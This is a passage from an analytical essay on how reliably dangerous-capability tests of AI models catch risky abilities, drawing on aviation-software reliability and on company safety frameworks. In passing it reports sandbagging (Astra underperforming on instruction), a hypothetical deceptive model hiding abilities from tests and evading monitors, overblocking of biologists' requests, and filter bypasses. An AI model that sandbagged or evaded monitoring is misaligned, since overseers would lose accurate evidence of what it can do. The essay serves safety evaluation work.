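Developers share detailed threat models for biology and hacking, and the same pathways come up with every new AI model, which supports a high estimate of how often dangerous capabilities get tested. The low estimate allows for dangers that are hard to study. For example, METR notes that trials of AI helping expert teams with novel weapons will be much harder to run than trials with novices, so that route to harm gets less testing.

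**Elicited.** The low value reflects the gap between METR's score and Anthropic's, and the abilities that appeared only when AISI allowed larger token budgets. Faults can also go unnoticed for a while, as when Anthropic discovered during its testing of Mythos 5 that tool errors had slightly affected its earlier scores for Opus 4.8. The high value suits a developer that uses a helpful-only model, trains it on the task and has months to work with it.

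**Shown.** Automated attempts are easy to repeat, so a developer can run enough of them to reveal most abilities that its testers have already brought out. The value is lower when the verdict depends on a trial with people. Some of the trials above would justify a value far below 0.8 on their own, but developers rarely rely on a single trial.

**Acted on.** OpenAI's response to the evidence on Astra supports a high value. The low value allows for borderline results and for developers not having stated what score would change their minds.

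Multiplying the middle values gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 65%. Elicitation has the largest effect because it is the most uncertain. The four links are unlikely to all be at their lowest by chance, but a rushed release could lower several at once. If a developer barely tests for dangerous capabilities, the first link alone could bring sensitivity close to zero.

In a year with 25 positive cases, evaluations would miss about nine at the middle estimate and about two at the high estimate of 91%. Even at the high estimate, the chance of missing none is only about 10% if misses are independent.

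These averages hide a large difference between models just over a threshold and models far above it. When a model is just over the threshold, weak elicitation or an unlucky sample can easily push its score below the cut-off, and decision-makers can reasonably disagree about what the score means. Values of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 give 35%. Even a clumsy test usually produces an alarming result for a model far above the threshold, where values of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 give 91%. If positive cases are split evenly between the two kinds, the average is 63%, close to the middle estimate, and nearly nine in ten misses involve models just over the threshold.

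### The case for a much higher figure

The four-link estimate leaves out the precautionary ratings that developers have repeatedly given when they could not rule out a danger. Suppose these ratings catch 80% of cases where the evaluation covers the right pathway but fails at a later link. In the middle estimate, those cases make up 25% of positives, so sensitivity rises from 65% to 85%. If threat modelling also covers 98% of dangers and precautionary ratings catch 90% of the later failures, sensitivity reaches 95%.

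Gradual progress helps too, because several models may come close to a threshold before one crosses it, and a single warning can lead the developer to adopt safeguards that stay in place for all later models. If three models in a row come close, and each has an independent 50% chance of triggering a warning, the developer will have safeguards in place before the crossing 87.5% of the time. An evaluation with 65% sensitivity would then catch about two-thirds of the remaining cases, bringing the total to about 96%.

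Anthropic handles CB-1 in much the same way. It says it would have classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because it had been unable to rule out the same ability in weaker models. The two automated results that fell short therefore did not change the safeguards.

A sensitivity above 90% is therefore plausible for familiar dangers at a careful developer. The argument is weaker for the first model to show a new kind of danger, because that model has no earlier rating to inherit and developers don't take precautions against a pathway nobody has considered. It is also weaker if ability jumps between releases, or if one blind spot hides all the near misses in a series.

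Developers may also assign fewer precautionary ratings as thresholds rise and the required safeguards become more expensive. For example, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5 a precautionary CB-2 rating, though it still restricted the model's biology work.

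## What can be done if testing alone cannot be sensitive enough?

Even the most favourable of these estimates, a sensitivity of about 96%, falls short of the 99.8% that evaluators would need for a 95% chance of catching all 25 positive cases in a year. They would also struggle to prove that they had reached 99.8%, because they would have to catch about 1,500 known dangerous models in a row, which would take 60 years at 25 a year. Engineers who build flight-control software met a similar problem decades ago, and regulators had to rely on something other than testing.

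### Why tests could not certify aircraft software

Civil aviation typically requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

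Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails once every ten billion hours on average, so one copy would have to run for about 1.1 million years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and even 10,000 running at once would need 114 years.

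A long run without failures is not very reassuring either. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other knowledge, software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, but the chance that it will run another billion is about one in a million. An observer who already trusted the software can end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the initial trust.

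A similar formula applies to a method's track record. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this reasoning, an evaluation team that had caught ten out of ten known dangerous models would have a 92% chance of catching the next one.

Engineers hoped to do better by combining programs that fail independently. Experiments can reveal that programs fail together too often, but Butler and Finelli argue that they can't confirm independence at the level required. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If a shared flaw made them fail together once in ten million hours instead, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

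Regulators therefore turned to other evidence. The guidelines for airliner software prescribe good engineering practice and documentation rather than a numerical limit on errors, because the drafting committee did not trust any available method of estimating errors. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not show that software meets the requirement. *IEC 61508*, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

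Another approach is to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that needed more reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly recommend designing systems so that their reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure.

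Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their main conclusion still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the scoring. AI testers are in much the same position, since they can run thousands of attempts cheaply but may be using the wrong prompts or a faulty scorer.

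AI developers could copy the nuclear rule by limiting how much they trust a clean result. For example, a developer could assume a sensitivity of no more than 90%, whatever its testers report. If the base rate and the false alarm rate were both 10%, it would then have to treat every model that passes as having at least a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and plan the release accordingly.

### Acting at a lower score

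A safety margin is the distance between the score that triggers action and the level believed to be dangerous. It mainly makes up for weak elicitation. In the earlier example, capable users succeed on 60% of tasks, testers on only 40%, and the developer acts if the testers' score reaches 50%. With 100 independent tasks, the test catches the model 3% of the time. If the developer lowers the threshold to 30%, the test catches it about 98% of the time.

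The margin causes more false alarms, as any lower cut-off does. Suppose another model also scores 40%, but its testers have already brought out everything it can do. This model is ten points below the danger level, but the developer will flag it just as often. Developers that can show their elicitation gap is small should therefore be allowed a smaller margin, which would also give developers a reason to improve their elicitation.

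The margin also has to cover growth between tests and random error in the scores:

action score = danger level − elicitation gap − (monthly growth × months between tests) − allowance for random error

In the earlier example of a developer that tests every three months, growth of 4 points a month lowered the action score from 80 to 68. Allowing another 10 points for the elicitation gap and 5 for random error lowers it to 53. If the elicitation gap is really 20 points, only 2 of the 12 points allowed for growth remain, enough for two weeks.

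Anthropic had trouble putting such a margin into practice. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy required a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques.

In October 2024, Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushing elicitation. Some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In the example above, the longer interval would require another 12 points of margin for growth, so it would help only if the extra preparation narrowed the elicitation gap by more than 12 points.

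A margin could compensate for some sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on dangerous-knowledge questions, Astra's accuracy fell by about 16 points, which a 20-point margin would cover. But a model trying to pass as harmless might lower its score further, and no margin helps if the test omits the relevant pathway to harm.

Margins also work best when ability grows smoothly. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can build a structure to withstand more stress than it will meet in use, whereas software often fails because of a specific combination of events, with no obvious stress to design for. AI models may fall somewhere in between, because a model's average score may rise steadily while it suddenly learns the one step it was missing in an attack.

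### Safeguards that do not wait for a positive test

A developer can also apply safeguards by default and relax them only when it has good evidence that a model is harmless. If an evaluation then misses a dangerous ability, the safeguards are already in place. This can make up for a failure at any stage, from threat modelling to the final decision, provided that the safeguards cover that ability.

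Anthropic already handles known kinds of chemical and biological weapons in much this way, and its current policy commits it to maintaining or improving its existing protections.

With default safeguards, the question also becomes whether the safeguards hold, not whether the model is dangerous. This is easier to measure because dangerous models are scarce, while a developer can attack its own filters thousands of times. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. It compared the system with the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic judged that it had met its goal of finding at least as much with its own method as all the bounty participants found together. That is a demanding comparison, but a well-funded state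 team could still do better than both the system and the participants.

The main burden falls on legitimate users, such as the biologists whose harmless requests Fable 5 blocked. Exempting vetted users reduces that burden but creates opportunities to misuse a trusted account.

Default safeguards also cover only the dangers that someone has listed. Anthropic, for example, expanded its cyber safeguards to stop people from using its models to find new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

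### Catching misses after release

After release, a developer can still notice a missed ability and restrict the model before anyone causes harm. Let *c* be the share of missed cases that these later layers stop in time. The share of all positive cases that get past both the tests and the later layers is then

(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)

The table also gives the expected number per year if there are 25 positive cases.

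| Share of misses stopped later (*c*) | Tests catch 65% | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% (8.8 a year) | 10% (2.5 a year) |
| 50% | 17.5% (4.4 a year) | 5% (1.3 a year) |
| 80% | 7% (1.8 a year) | 2% (0.5 a year) |
| 95% | 1.8% (0.4 a year) | 0.5% (0.1 a year) |

If tests catch only 65% of positive cases and later safeguards stop 80% of the misses, 7% of positive cases get through, compared with 10% when tests catch 90% and no safeguards follow.

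In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring that analyses them in more detail, and a rapid response when someone finds a way round the safeguards. If each layer stopped half of the misuse that reached it, the four together would stop about 94% of all misuse.

Monitoring has to work faster than the attacker. If detection and harm each happen at a constant average rate, independently of each other, the chance that detection comes first is

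*c* = average time to harm / (average time to harm + average time to detection)

If a developer takes a month on average to detect an ability that testing missed, it will catch the problem in time in 83% of cases where an attacker needs five months, but in only about 20% where an attacker needs a week. Monitoring is therefore likely to be more useful against slow laboratory work than against a quick cyberattack. Even in biology, though, the developer has to act before the attacker has all the necessary advice.

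A staged release gives the developer more time by letting a small group of vetted users work with the model first. If these users have a 10% chance each month of exposing a missed ability, they will expose 27% of misses in three months and 72% in a year. A small group may find less than the general public would, as the quick discovery of the Fable 5 bypass suggests.

The drawback is delay, which also keeps useful tools from defenders outside the first group. A year is a long time when developers replace their models every few months. Some developers may still accept long delays. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause limits misuse by the public, but not theft of the weights or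 harm from a model that staff already use inside the company.

### When the layers share a blind spot

The formula (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) is exact only if *c* is the share that monitoring stops among the cases the tests missed. A developer will usually measure its monitoring on dangers it knows about, which are also the dangers its tests are most likely to catch. Using the measured share for *c* assumes that the tests and the monitoring fail independently.

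Suppose tests catch 65% of positive cases and monitoring stops 80% of known kinds of misuse. If the two failed independently, 7% of positive cases would get past both. Now suppose that a fifth of the misses involve pathways that nobody has thought of, so that the monitoring doesn't look for them either. The share that gets past both rises to

0.35 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 12.6%

Even perfect monitoring of every known pathway would leave 7%. As with a second evaluator, another layer helps most if it works differently from the others. For example, reports from hospitals or companies under attack could reveal a pathway that neither the testers nor the monitors had considered, though some harm would already have occurred.

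A deceptive model could weaken several layers of protection at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. One limitation it lists is that these covert abilities may be stronger than the company believes. If so, a model might hide an ability in tests and also evade the monitoring meant to catch it later.

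Extra layers can still help. In software, *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that separately developed versions are more reliable together than a single version, though experts disagree about how much. Developers should expect some benefit from a new layer, but they should not multiply its failure rate by the others' without evidence that the layers fail independently.

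For models with open weights, *c* may be close to zero, because the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Suppose tests catch 90% of positive cases, and 5 of the year's 25 involve open weights. If later layers stop 80% of misses in hosted models and none in open ones, the expected number of uncaught cases is 0.5 for the five open models, more than the 0.4 for the 20 hosted ones.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first offer it as a hosted service for several months. If users or researchers found a dangerous capability that the tests had missed, the developer could still withdraw the model. The developer would have to protect the weights from theft in the meantime.

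### What rules and company frameworks require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each developer judges how large the margin should be, but it must allow for weak elicitation and for abilities that improve after the assessment. Signatories must also try to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they worry about. They must have independent outsiders test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified testers.

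Company frameworks also leave much to judgement. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide a form of safety margin, and OpenAI's precautionary High ratings in effect do too. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. Even so, the weaker commitment makes it less certain that Anthropic will act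 on a correct test result.

The policy requires Anthropic to have an external reviewer examine a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. The reviewers assess Anthropic's evidence and reasoning but don't have to repeat the tests.

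Outside evaluators embedded in a company could notice a skipped test or a warning that managers dismissed, which a tester with only a few days of access would probably miss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require such evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits. Anthropic, which he heads, has already begun working with embedded evaluators. But they might come to share the company's assumptions.

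In the United States, federal arrangements remain largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,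 Safety Promises*.

California's law has more force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague commitments are also harder to break, so the law may encourage developers to promise less.

Neither the EU code nor Anthropic's policy sets a maximum miss rate. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the twelve companies they assessed scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance for risk, nobody can work out how sensitive the tests need to be.

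Aviation engineers derive the requirement for each part from a goal for the whole aircraft, and regulators could do something similar for AI. Suppose society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year from missed abilities, there are 25 positive cases, and one in a hundred uncaught cases leads to catastrophe. Then at most 0.4% of positive cases may get past both the tests and the later layers. The later layers must stop 96% of the misses if tests catch 90% of positive cases, and almost 99% if tests catch 65%.

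Some safety engineers oppose such targets, arguing that nobody can show that complex software meets them, so demanding numbers wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calculating how little confidence the evidence supports is useful in itself. For AI, theirs seems the better argument, provided regulators treat figures like 96% as claims developers must support with evidence. A developer could start by testing its evaluators on models known to be dangerous, and its monitoring on cases those evaluators missed.
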